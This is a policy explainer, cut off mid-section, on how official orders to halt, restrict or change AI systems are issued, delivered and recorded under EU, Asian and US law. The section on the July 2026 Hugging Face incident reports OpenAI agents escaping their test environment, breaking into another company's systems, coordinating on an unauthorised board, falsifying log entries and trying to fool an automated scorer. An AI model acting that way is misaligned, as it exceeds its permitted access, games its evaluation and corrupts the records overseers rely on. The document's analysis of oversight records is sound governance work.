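# Recording official orders to halt, restrict or change AI systems

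## What an intervention order is and which moments its record must capture

An intervention order is a binding instruction from a public authority to halt, restrict or change an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The oversight body that issues it can be a regulator, a ministry, an emergency service, or someone acting under the powers of one of these. The addressee is the company or person who must carry out the order. This is usually the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, but it can also be the deployer, such as a bank or hospital that uses the system under its own authority.

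Governments have long given orders of this kind about other machines. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, grounded Boeing's 737-8 and 737-9 by emergency order in March 2019. Orders about AI are much newer, and an AI system is harder to monitor than a grounded aircraft. It may run on servers in several countries, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has stopped, so they rely heavily on the record. A useful record lets someone who was not involved work out, months later, what the authority ordered, when the addressee learned of it and when the system's behaviour changed.

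A halt order stops the system or a service built on it. In October 2023, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars. A constraining order leaves the system running within narrower limits. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. A change order requires the recipient to alter the system itself. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos.

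In practice, an order of one kind can have the effect of another. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice and switched both models off for everyone, so an order to constrain had the effect of a halt. The record therefore needs one entry for what the authority ordered and another for what happened to the system.

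### Who may issue one

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the fullest count of halting powers, examined forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, international texts, technical standards and company policies. It found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Six of the seven give a public authority the power to order the stop.

| Law | Who may give the order | What the order reaches | When |
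|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 79, 82 and 83 | National market surveillance authorities | The system's availability on the market | A breach of the Act, or a risk despite compliance |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The model's availability on the market | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | The running system | Imminent harm to life or body |
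| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Minister of Science and ICT | The company's provision of the system | After an investigation finds a breach |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Competent state agency | The running system and its market availability | A serious incident; for older systems, a risk of serious harm |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Regulators | The service | The company refuses to correct a breach, or the circumstances are serious |
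| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Regulators | The service, or new registrations for it | A breach; a full stop if the company refuses to correct it or the circumstances are serious |

The seventh law, California's AI Transparency Act, targets the use of a system. If a provider learns that a licensee has modified a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours and the licensee must stop using the system. Government lawyers may sue to enforce this, but the system keeps running for the provider's other licensees.

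Only the AI laws of Korea and Vietnam let a public authority act on a system while it is running. Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in an emergency, because any agency head may use it and no institution exists to carry it out. None of the seven targets the company itself. Texas law lets the state suspend a firm's licence to carry on an activity, but Perez did not count this because it is not directed at a system.

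Thirteen of the forty laws are state statutes on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and counting them as one raises the share from seven in forty to seven in twenty-eight. Perez also excluded laws, such as vehicle codes, that govern older activities in which AI is now used. Neither the Cruise suspension nor the Commerce letter, which rested on export-control law, was issued under any of the forty. The survey is therefore good evidence that few AI-specific laws provide for stopping AI systems, but weak evidence that authorities lack the power to stop them. A record-keeping rule that covered only orders under AI statutes would have missed the Commerce letter, the best-known order of 2026.

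Perez found no AI-specific legal instrument in the United States that lets an authority stop a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two House members introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to stop running a model, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use or shut a system down.

### Articles 79 and 93 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, must evaluate an AI system when it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach of the Act, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if other product law requires it. If the operator does too little, the authority must itself prohibit, restrict,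 withdraw or recall the system, and must notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, or within 30 days for practices the Act bans outright, the measure counts as justified.

There are therefore two orders, each with its own start. The European Commission's *Article 79* page also lists what the notification must contain: the identity and origin of the system, its supply chain, the alleged breach and the risk, the nature and duration of the measures, and the operator's arguments. The list does not include when the operator received the order or whether the system stopped.

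These market powers can also stop the use of systems already deployed. Withdrawing a product from sale does not switch off the copies in use, but, as Perez points out, the Act's definition of recall includes "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* page gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the procedure applies. But amendments that took force in July postponed most duties for high-risk systems, those in sensitive uses such as hiring or in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Since an Article 79 order depends on a breach, authorities can for now use it mainly against breaches of duties already in force, such as the bans on certain practices.

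Article 93 covers general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The request is binding, because a provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision. The record must show the date of that decision, because that is when a voluntary commitment becomes an order.

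The July amendments also moved some of the national powers to the EU's AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the Office alone now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and those that form part of very large online platforms. It must notify the national authority for the market concerned before it restricts or recalls such a system. The file on an order about a large company's own chatbot would thus include a notification dated before the company heard anything.

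### What is not an order

An intervention order is an instruction from a public authority that the addressee must obey. It concerns what an AI system does or whether people may use it.

Pressing an operator's own stop button is not in itself an intervention order, because no public authority has any power over the button. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to let its human overseer interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt. If the overseer presses the button because a regulator has ordered a halt, the press is one step in carrying out that order. A company's own decision to shelve or pause a model is not an order either. In August 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could not rule out that a model in development called Astra had reached OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber capability. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls,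 a decision it made itself and could reverse alone.

Unlike an order, an incident report goes from the company to the authority. It may well lead to an order, because Article 73, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires an authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. The order's record should refer to the report, because the report shows when the authority first knew of the danger.

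A demand for documents is sometimes binding, but it never changes the AI system itself. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can demand documents from model providers, and the AI Office can do the same for the systems it supervises. When the Office makes a "simple request", it must tell the company that it has no duty to answer, and when it decides to compel an answer, it must state the fines and the right to go to court. This rule is worth copying because anyone who reads the letter later can tell whether the company had to answer.

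OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 has left people guessing. In late June 2026, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to give the model only to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request and described it as the first of its kind before a launch. OpenAI agreed. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, and OpenAI launched it publicly on 9 July.

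The White House request was not an order under this definition, because nobody has identified a power behind it or a penalty for refusing it. The word "request" does not settle the matter, since a Korean agency head also "requests" an emergency shutdown and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez traces the arrangement to voluntary agreements between the company and the government, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contrasted its own voluntary position with Anthropic's. After a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given the launch a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

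It seems better to count only instructions backed by a legal power as intervention orders, and to record requests like the one to OpenAI under their own label, with the office that asked, its exact words, the time, and a statement that compliance is voluntary. A request that no sensible company would refuse does have nearly the same effect as an order. Two weeks before the request to OpenAI, the same government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI's managers could imagine what a refusal might bring. But two people reading the same file could disagree about how much pressure amounts to an order, whereas both can check whether a legal power existed.

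Without a public record of that sort, simple facts about GPT-5.6 remain in dispute. Axios reported that the government approved the partners, while OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Accounts also differ on whether the limit ended because officials cleared the model or because OpenAI decided to launch it.

GPT-5.6 also supplies the other hard case. OpenAI runs classifiers, automated checks that examine the model's output as it appears, and in higher-risk cases they may pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. This is not an intervention order, because one machine is stopping another and no authority is giving an order to anyone. Interruptions like this may be routine, so a regulator would not want a file on each. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes six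 that a control layer might apply to an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools: pause the agent, escalate to a human, narrow its permissions, modify its action, defer the action or roll it back.

If an oversight body has ordered the company to install the monitor or set its threshold, that instruction is the order, and the later pauses are evidence that the company is carrying it out. If an authority let its own software issue halts, those would also be orders, provided that they were legally binding and a named official was accountable for them.

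### The seven moments

In an invented case, a company runs an AI agent that renews prescriptions for several hundred pharmacies. A health regulator learns that the agent has been renewing one drug at double the dose. The regulator orders the company to stop all renewals but still lets the agent answer questions.

| Moment | What happens | Time | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | An official signs the order | Tuesday, 09:00 | The regulator's file |
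| Receipt | The order reaches the company's address for official notices | 09:04 | The delivery system |
| Acknowledgement | The duty manager replies and repeats what the company must stop | 09:31 | The reply itself |
| Execution | An engineer withdraws the agent's access to the renewal service | 09:52 | The company's system log |
| Effect | The last renewal in the queue goes through, and none follows | 10:40 | The pharmacies' records |
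| Verification | An inspector sends trial requests, checks with pharmacies and finds no renewal after 10:40 | 14:15 | The inspector's notes |
| Release | The regulator lifts the order after the company corrects the fault | Thursday of the next week, 16:00 | The notice of release |

The engineer did what the order required at 09:52, but wrong doses still went out for another 48 minutes, until 10:40, because requests that the agent had already sent were waiting in a queue. Perez describes the general problem that other software may still carry out a model's instructions after the model has been stopped from producing more. If the company had recorded only "complied, 09:52", the entry would have been true but would have misled readers about when the wrong doses stopped.

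If the order had allowed one hour from receipt, the company would have executed it 12 minutes before the deadline, but the order would have taken effect 36 minutes after it. Whether the company complied would depend on whether the deadline applied to execution or to effect, and nobody could argue the point without both times. The four minutes before receipt depend on the regulator and its delivery system, and the 27 minutes before acknowledgement depend on how the company staffs its desk.

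An order may be lifted in stages. The Commerce Department first exempted certain trusted partners from the licence rule for one of Anthropic's two models. Days later it lifted the controls on both, but kept the right to reimpose them if the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The record may therefore need several release entries, each with its scope and conditions. Verification may never happen. The AI Act obliges deployers, providers and authorities to notify one another in a chain, but Perez found nothing in that chain that requires anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

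### Logs, records and audit trails

A log is a sequence of event entries that a system produces or a person keeps. In the invented case, the company's server log would show which account withdrew which permission at 09:52, but not why. An engineer withdrawing the permission during routine maintenance would have left the same entry.

The record of a single order contains its text, the acknowledgement, the relevant log entries, the inspector's notes and the release. An audit trail is a set of such records, linked so that an outsider can reconstruct who did what, when and on what authority. Often the link is just the order's reference number, which the engineer types into the change request so that an auditor can trace the order from the official's signature to the server and back. Without that number, the auditor has to infer that the order led to the change because both are timed to the same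 morning.

Tallam bases a design for controlling AI agents on this distinction, and argues that audit is evidence produced for the auditor, the regulator and the incident responder, "not logging tagged for compliance". In the design, a single evidence record ties each decision to the steps that carried it out across network, identity, device and data controls. This suits halts well, because they usually need action in more than one place. Tallam has so far tested only the core of the design, not a full system with live agents. The design also deals with decisions inside a company, so the regulator's part of the record would have to come from elsewhere.

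The addressee wants the record to prove compliance, which matters when a fine may reach 3% of turnover. Courts and the public need it to judge the authority. A customer of Anthropic has already sued over the June directive, and the company's logs are of little help in a case like that. It depends on what officials knew when they signed and what power they relied on, which only the authority can have recorded at the time.

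Accident investigators also need records from before the order. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez warns that cutting the power to a server may corrupt the logs that would explain what happened, so the entry for the order's execution should include what people saved before they acted.

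The remaining use is learning which stops work, and a lack of good records already makes this harder. Perez had two language models from rival companies independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in 972 (about 80%) of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept for analysis. In 273 of those 972, the two models disagreed about whether somebody could have used an existing means of stopping the system or whether the means or the authority was missing. Some of the disagreement is about categories, such as how to class an operator who could have switched a system off but whom nobody could compel to do so. Perez concedes that some of it comes from incomplete reports, and records made at the time would help with that.

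## What AI law and standards already require to be logged and reported

Several laws already require AI companies to log events or report incidents, but complying with these laws mostly does not produce the necessary record of an official order. Legislators wrote these duties to catch malfunctions, whereas an order comes from outside the company, sometimes when nothing in the system has failed.

### Event logs under the EU AI Act

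Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people notice when the system may be becoming dangerous or undergoing a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers follow how the system is running. Article 79 defines the danger meant here, so the logs should help an authority decide whether to give an order under that article, but Article 12 does not require the logs to record the order.

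The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. If an authority ordered a police force to stop using such a system, the end time of the last use would be good evidence of when the force stopped. The provider of a recruitment tool has no such list and must work out which events matter.

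Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The log entries relevant to a single order may therefore be split between two companies.

The AI Office has five years to act against an infringement by the companies it supervises, under the amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026. A company that keeps its logs for only six months could lawfully delete the entries that show when it obeyed an order long before the Office asked for them. But the regulation also lets the Office oblige these companies to retain data and documents, and an official who issues an order would be wise to use that power the same day.

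None of these logging duties applies yet, because the July regulation postponed them, along with other high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Some of the systems that an authority may want to stop in 2028 will therefore have no legally required log.

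The regulation also removed machinery, including industrial robots, from the products to which these articles apply directly. Cars and aircraft were already excluded. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Serious incidents and the AI Office's decisions

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that does not yet know everything may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

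The provider must tell the authority before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This can conflict with an order to change the system quickly, so the order's record should include the time the provider told the authority what it was about to alter.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the article applies, and the July amendments did not move it. But they did postpone Article 6, which determines what counts as a high-risk system. Article 73 therefore seems to be in force without yet binding anyone, and its duties should begin in practice in December 2027. Providers can prepare with the draft guidance and report form in the European Commission's *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*.

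Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, follow a different timetable. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they report within two to 15 days, send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that. An order given in the third week could appear in the next update.

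Article 75c, a new provision, is the closest the Act comes to a compliance record. When the AI Office finds that a company under its supervision has broken the rules, it can order the company to take measures within a set period. The company must tell the Office what it intends to do and, once it has acted, describe what it did. An outsider could compare the order, the plan and the description. But the company does not have to give the hour it acted, and the provision does not require anyone to check that the system's behaviour changed.

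### The two draft standards

Article 12 doesn't specify what most logs must contain, so standards bodies are drafting two documents that do. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging among other subjects and refers to ISO/IEC 24970. The European text has more legal weight, because a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act.

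ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 were both still drafts in mid-2026. National bodies voted on an earlier version of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had become a final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, at which national bodies vote and comment.

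VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes the international draft as it stood in December 2025. Under the draft, a system makes log entries during routine operation, when automated monitoring checks its performance or safety, and when a user or operator intervenes. Error entries record the error's code and severity, and what followed, such as a retry, a fallback or an escalation to a person. Other fields include timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy allows, user identities. An annex offers a sample data structure, called an information model, that providers can adapt.

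The events listed in VDE's summary do not include commands from an authority. If an operator halted a system on a regulator's order, the log would show only a human intervention. The European draft distinguishes changes in internal factors, such as sensor values, from changes in external factors, such as users or the environment. One could class an order as an external change, though that stretches the category. The standard imposes no fixed schema, so a provider can already add a field for an order number without departing from it.

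Checklists for compliance staff could repeat this omission. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads companies' compliance questionnaires and identifies technical gaps. Its mandatory log fields are the system's identity, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and risk flags. A log with all six would pass even if it recorded no orders. The list is the paper's interpretation of the Act, since Article 12 prescribes fields only for biometric systems. The paper does class entries that omit the system's version as defective. The version is the most important detail for an order to change a system, because an auditor has to know which version was running before the deadline and which one after it.

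### State laws on frontier models

The US states of California, New York and Illinois require developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". New York's definition, which is typical, covers certain thefts of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which the model deceives its developer.

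| Law | Applies from | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 August 2026, in practice December 2027 | 2, 10 or 15 days | The provider's awareness of the incident | Market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
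| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A finding that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

California, Illinois and New York all shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent danger to life. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the California limit. In Illinois, the developer must separately notify the police or a public safety authority within that time, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

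The required reports contain little detail. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The form does not have to include the time of day or when the developer learned the facts. The 72-hour deadline may run from when the developer learned them, so an official could not tell from these items alone whether the report was late. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes much the same required contents for California.

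The New York list does not include what the developer did to stop the harm or whether an authority told it to. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. The state could require this information without new legislation, because the new office can make rules and, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, may add a requirement for follow-up reports after an incident.

None of the three laws is among the seven in which Perez found a binding requirement to stop something. An office that receives an alarming report would need to get the power to give an order from another source, or pass the report to an authority that has that power. New York's law allows its office to pass reports on. The time of that transfer belongs in the order's record because it shows when the authority with the power to act was first informed.

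### Which of the seven moments these rules capture

In the table below, "partly" means that an entry would probably exist but would not identify the order or would lack its exact time.

| Regime | Issue | Receipt | Acknowledgement | Execution | Effect | Verification | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 logs | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| AI Act, Article 73 reports | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
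| AI Act, Article 75c decisions | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 (drafts) | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Articles 19 and 26(6) have no row because they require existing log entries to be kept but don't add new ones. The logs are most informative about execution, where an operator's intervention should leave a trace, and release, where use of the system visibly resumes. They can mislead even about an order's effect. In the invented pharmacy case, the agent's own log would miss the queued renewals, which other companies' software continued to process until 10:40.

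The "no" entries for incident reports are less serious than they look, because a report is usually sent before any authority has decided what to do and so can't describe the order. The report can still establish the date of the event.

### What outsiders could reconstruct at Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders had a rare chance to work from an AI company's logs. The evaluation organisation METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the unauthorised message board the agents used to coordinate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. It describes no intervention order, but an inspector checking compliance with one would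 depend on the same sort of material.

The investigators could count the agents that used the board (about 1,200) and those that joined the attack (about 700), and could follow the activity from day to day. The transcripts also included the agents' reasoning, which suggested that they were trying mainly to understand how an automated scorer would judge their work, and less to steal answers.

The timing data was much weaker. Each transcript had an approximate start and end but no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the available time and computing budget. METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates were accurate enough to graph activity by the hour, but they would not show whether a company had met a one-hour deadline with 12 minutes to spare.

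Most transcripts also lacked some activity, partly because the agents' software environments had reset and wiped recent entries. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had falsified entries to show a different command from the one the system ran. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The copy of the message board dated from 20 July, and agents had gained administrator rights on the machines hosting the board by 19 July. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

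The most important gap for intervention orders concerns the night of 11 to 12 July, when a large share of the agents, from two batches with different start times, stopped at about the same moment. METR does not know why. A halt order would leave this pattern in a log, but so might a crash or a time limit, and the transcripts do not show whether anyone decided to stop the agents.

The evidence for the following day is far better because two companies' records agree. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access to its infrastructure on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts show the agents losing access then.

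OpenAI also told METR that it had afterwards deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and barred its researchers from using it. METR could not query the model and published the statement with attribution to OpenAI. If an authority had ordered the deactivation, this statement would be a poor record of compliance because it does not include the time, the person responsible or a way to verify it.

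Some of these limits came from the terms of access. OpenAI set the dates and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies, so METR had no mandate to establish who at the company had tried to stop what. OpenAI also assembled the data. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, received a set of 1,196 on their last visit, and revised their report substantially as the evidence grew. Because there was so much text, they had AI agents do most of the reading, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits, and one agent overlooked a large amount of data in an early draft of a figure. It would cost almost nothing by comparison for an official to note an order when it is made.

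### How incident logs and order records should refer to each other

A single incident can require several reports before any authority has given an order. If a frontier model injured people in 2027, its developer might have to file reports with California, New York and two offices in Illinois, each of which may assign its own reference number. The developer therefore needs to put its own incident number on all the reports to show that they concern the same event.

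In the pharmacy case, suppose the company reports the double doses and the health regulator halts all renewals. A data protection authority then orders the company to preserve patients' records, and a week later the health regulator orders a corrected dosing table. One incident has now led to three orders. Suppose also that a patient whose renewal never arrived runs out of heart medicine and goes to hospital. The halt has caused a new incident, which the company may have to report to the same regulator that ordered the halt.

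A separate list of links between incidents and orders is better than a single "order number" field in the incident log, which cannot hold all this information. Each entry in the list gives the incident's number, the order's number, how the two are related, who asserted the relation and when. The incident log and the order's record can then both refer to the list.

The record should distinguish an incident that prompted an order from one that the order is said to have caused. An authority knows which incident prompted its order and can record this when it signs. Whether an order caused an incident is a conclusion that people may dispute for years, since the company that suffered under the order has a reason to blame it and the authority has a reason not to. A claim that an order caused an incident should therefore be entered first as an allegation, with the name of whoever made it. If an investigation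 confirms or rejects the claim, the investigators should add a new entry and leave the old one in place.

The incident report normally comes before the order, so someone has to add the order's number to the report later. The number could go in the amended reports in New York, the completed reports under Article 73 and the four-weekly updates on general-purpose models. New York exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law, but a published order could cite an incident number without disclosing the report's contents.

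Some orders will not stem from a reportable incident. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic rested on export-control law, which does not require one. Even if New York's law had been in force, the Hugging Face break-in might not have met its definition. METR describes no deaths or injuries, so the break-in would have to qualify under the clause on models that deceive their developer to escape its controls or monitoring. Lawyers could argue either way, because that clause also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, and METR found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that companies log such misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth. If the log numbered each event, an order could cite that number whether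 or not the event met the statutory definition.

### Whether orders need a record of their own

General logging is arguably enough. Software records events as they happen, so its entries are more trustworthy than a manager's later account of how promptly the company obeyed. If a system halts, its log should show the halt whether or not anyone labels it. A separate record costs money, which may matter to a small deployer, and it can contradict the log. If the final ISO/IEC 24970 or the Commission's guidance added an order number to the entry for a human intervention, an auditor could trace an order to its execution without a separate file.

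This argument is convincing about the execution of an order but weak about almost everything else. The official signs the order and the company receives it outside the AI system, so the system's logs cannot record either step. The logging duties also cover only high-risk systems, and will not apply before December 2027. A log is least informative when a halt order has worked, because a stopped system and a broken logger both produce no entries. METR's investigators had far more data than most inspectors will ever get, and still could not explain why hundreds of agents fell silent at once.

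Orders therefore seem to need their own record, but it can be short. It should contain the text of the order and the times that no system log contains, and refer to the logs for the rest. Copying log entries into it would create a second version of the same facts, which could lead to the contradictions that critics of a separate record fear. Only the order's reference number needs to be added to the logs. The authority has to assign that number when it issues the order so that engineers can enter it as they work.

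## Formal notice: what an order must say and how it is delivered

An order's reference number has to lead to a text that states clearly what the authority told the company to do. Formal notice means communicating the order in a form that establishes its content, its legal basis and when it takes effect. A phone call or a vague letter may be enough to stop a system, but later readers of the file will struggle to judge whether the company obeyed or whether the authority had the right to give the order.

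### The elements of an order

A complete order has ten elements. In the invented pharmacy case, the health regulator might have filled them in like this:

| Element | The regulator's entry |
|---|---|
| Issuing authority | The regulator's name, the signing official and a number to call to check that the order is genuine |
| Legal basis | The section of the statute that lets the regulator stop the service |
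| Addressee | The company's registered name and its address for official notices |
| System and version | The renewal agent, version 4.2, on every server that runs it |
| Required action | Stop all renewals and cancel those in the queue; the agent may still answer questions |
| Territorial scope | Pharmacies in the regulator's own country |
| Effective time | Binding on receipt; no renewal may go through more than one hour later |
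| Reasons | Eleven pharmacies report that the agent has doubled the dose of one drug since Sunday |
| Means of challenge | Appeal to a named court within 14 days, during which the order stays in force |
| Conditions of release | A corrected dosing table, and 200 test renewals without an error |

Two of these entries would have changed what happened. The engineer would have been prompted to empty the queue if the order had mentioned it. Nobody could argue about whether the company met the deadline, because the deadline here depends on the last renewal.

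The version matters because AI companies often change a system without renaming it. If the order identified the system only as "the renewal agent", the company could install a new version on Wednesday and claim that the order no longer applied. The regulator could also claim that the order applied to every renewal agent the company ever built.

### Article 9 of the Digital Services Act

The closest thing to a legal template is Article 9 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the 2022 law on online platforms and other intermediaries. It covers orders to act against illegal content, such as a post or a listing for a counterfeit medicine. Article 9 prescribes what an order must contain when it reaches the provider, but the power to issue the order must come from another EU or national law.

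The order must state its legal basis, identify the issuing authority, and explain why the content is illegal by reference to a specific provision. It must include enough information for the provider to find the content, usually an exact web address, and explain how the provider and the person who posted the content can seek redress. Its territorial scope may not go beyond what is strictly necessary. The authority must send it to the electronic contact point the provider has designated, in a language the provider has declared or with a translation of the main elements.

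Article 9 also requires the provider to tell the authority, without undue delay, whether and when it carried out the order. The authority passes the order and the provider's answer to its country's Digital Services Coordinator, which supervises platforms there, and the coordinator sends a copy of the order to the coordinators of the other member states. The provider must also inform the affected user of the order, the reasons for it, its territorial scope and the possible redress, either by the time it carries out the order or at another time that the authority sets.

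Under such a duty, the pharmacy company would write to the regulator, at perhaps 10:45, to say that the last renewal had gone through at 10:40. The pharmacies would learn why their renewals had stopped and how to object. Neither message is difficult to write, and AI law could adopt both duties almost unchanged.

The template needs some additions for AI. Article 9 can refer only to "effect" because a web address either works or it doesn't, but an AI company's answer should give the times of execution and effect separately. Article 9's list includes no deadline or conditions of release, perhaps because removal of illegal content is usually meant to last. It also omits a version number, which a web address makes unnecessary. The provider doesn't have to send any evidence, so the authority receives only a statement of compliance.

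### Legal service and registered delivery

Legal service means delivering a document in a way that the law accepts as proof that the addressee has it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sends some of its penalty notices by certified mail or courier. The date of service is the date the recipient signs for the notice, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. The company then has 15 business days to ask for a hearing.

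This method works for a fine, which can wait a few days, but a halt order would not bind the company until someone there signed. The method also records only a date.

The EU's 2014 regulation on electronic identification and trust services, known as eIDAS, provides a faster method, the qualified electronic registered delivery service. A company approved by a national supervisor carries the message. It must establish the sender's identity with a high level of confidence and identify the addressee before delivering the message. An electronic signature or seal makes any change to the message detectable, and a qualified timestamp records when it was sent and received.

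An EU court then presumes, unless someone proves otherwise, that the message is intact, that the identified sender sent it, that the identified addressee received it, and that the recorded dates and times are accurate. A court may also accept an ordinary email as evidence, but the regulator would have to prove these points if the company disputed them.

A registered message can still go unread, and proof of delivery does not prove that anyone understood it, so some industries require the recipient to repeat an instruction back. A company might also delay an order by not collecting it, because the service has to identify the addressee before handing it over. The law that creates the power to halt should therefore treat the order as received once the service makes it available at the company's registered address.

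That address should reach a desk that is staffed at all hours. The Digital Services Act requires providers to designate a contact point for authorities, and the AI Act requires many providers outside the EU to appoint a representative within it whom authorities can contact. Neither law requires these contacts to be available around the clock. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department addressed its order to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the two sides still disagree about how easy he was to reach that day.

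### The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) explains that BIS uses these letters to tell a company that it now needs a licence for particular goods, destinations or activities. The letter is private and binds immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never sent one so broad.

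The public record allows the following timeline.

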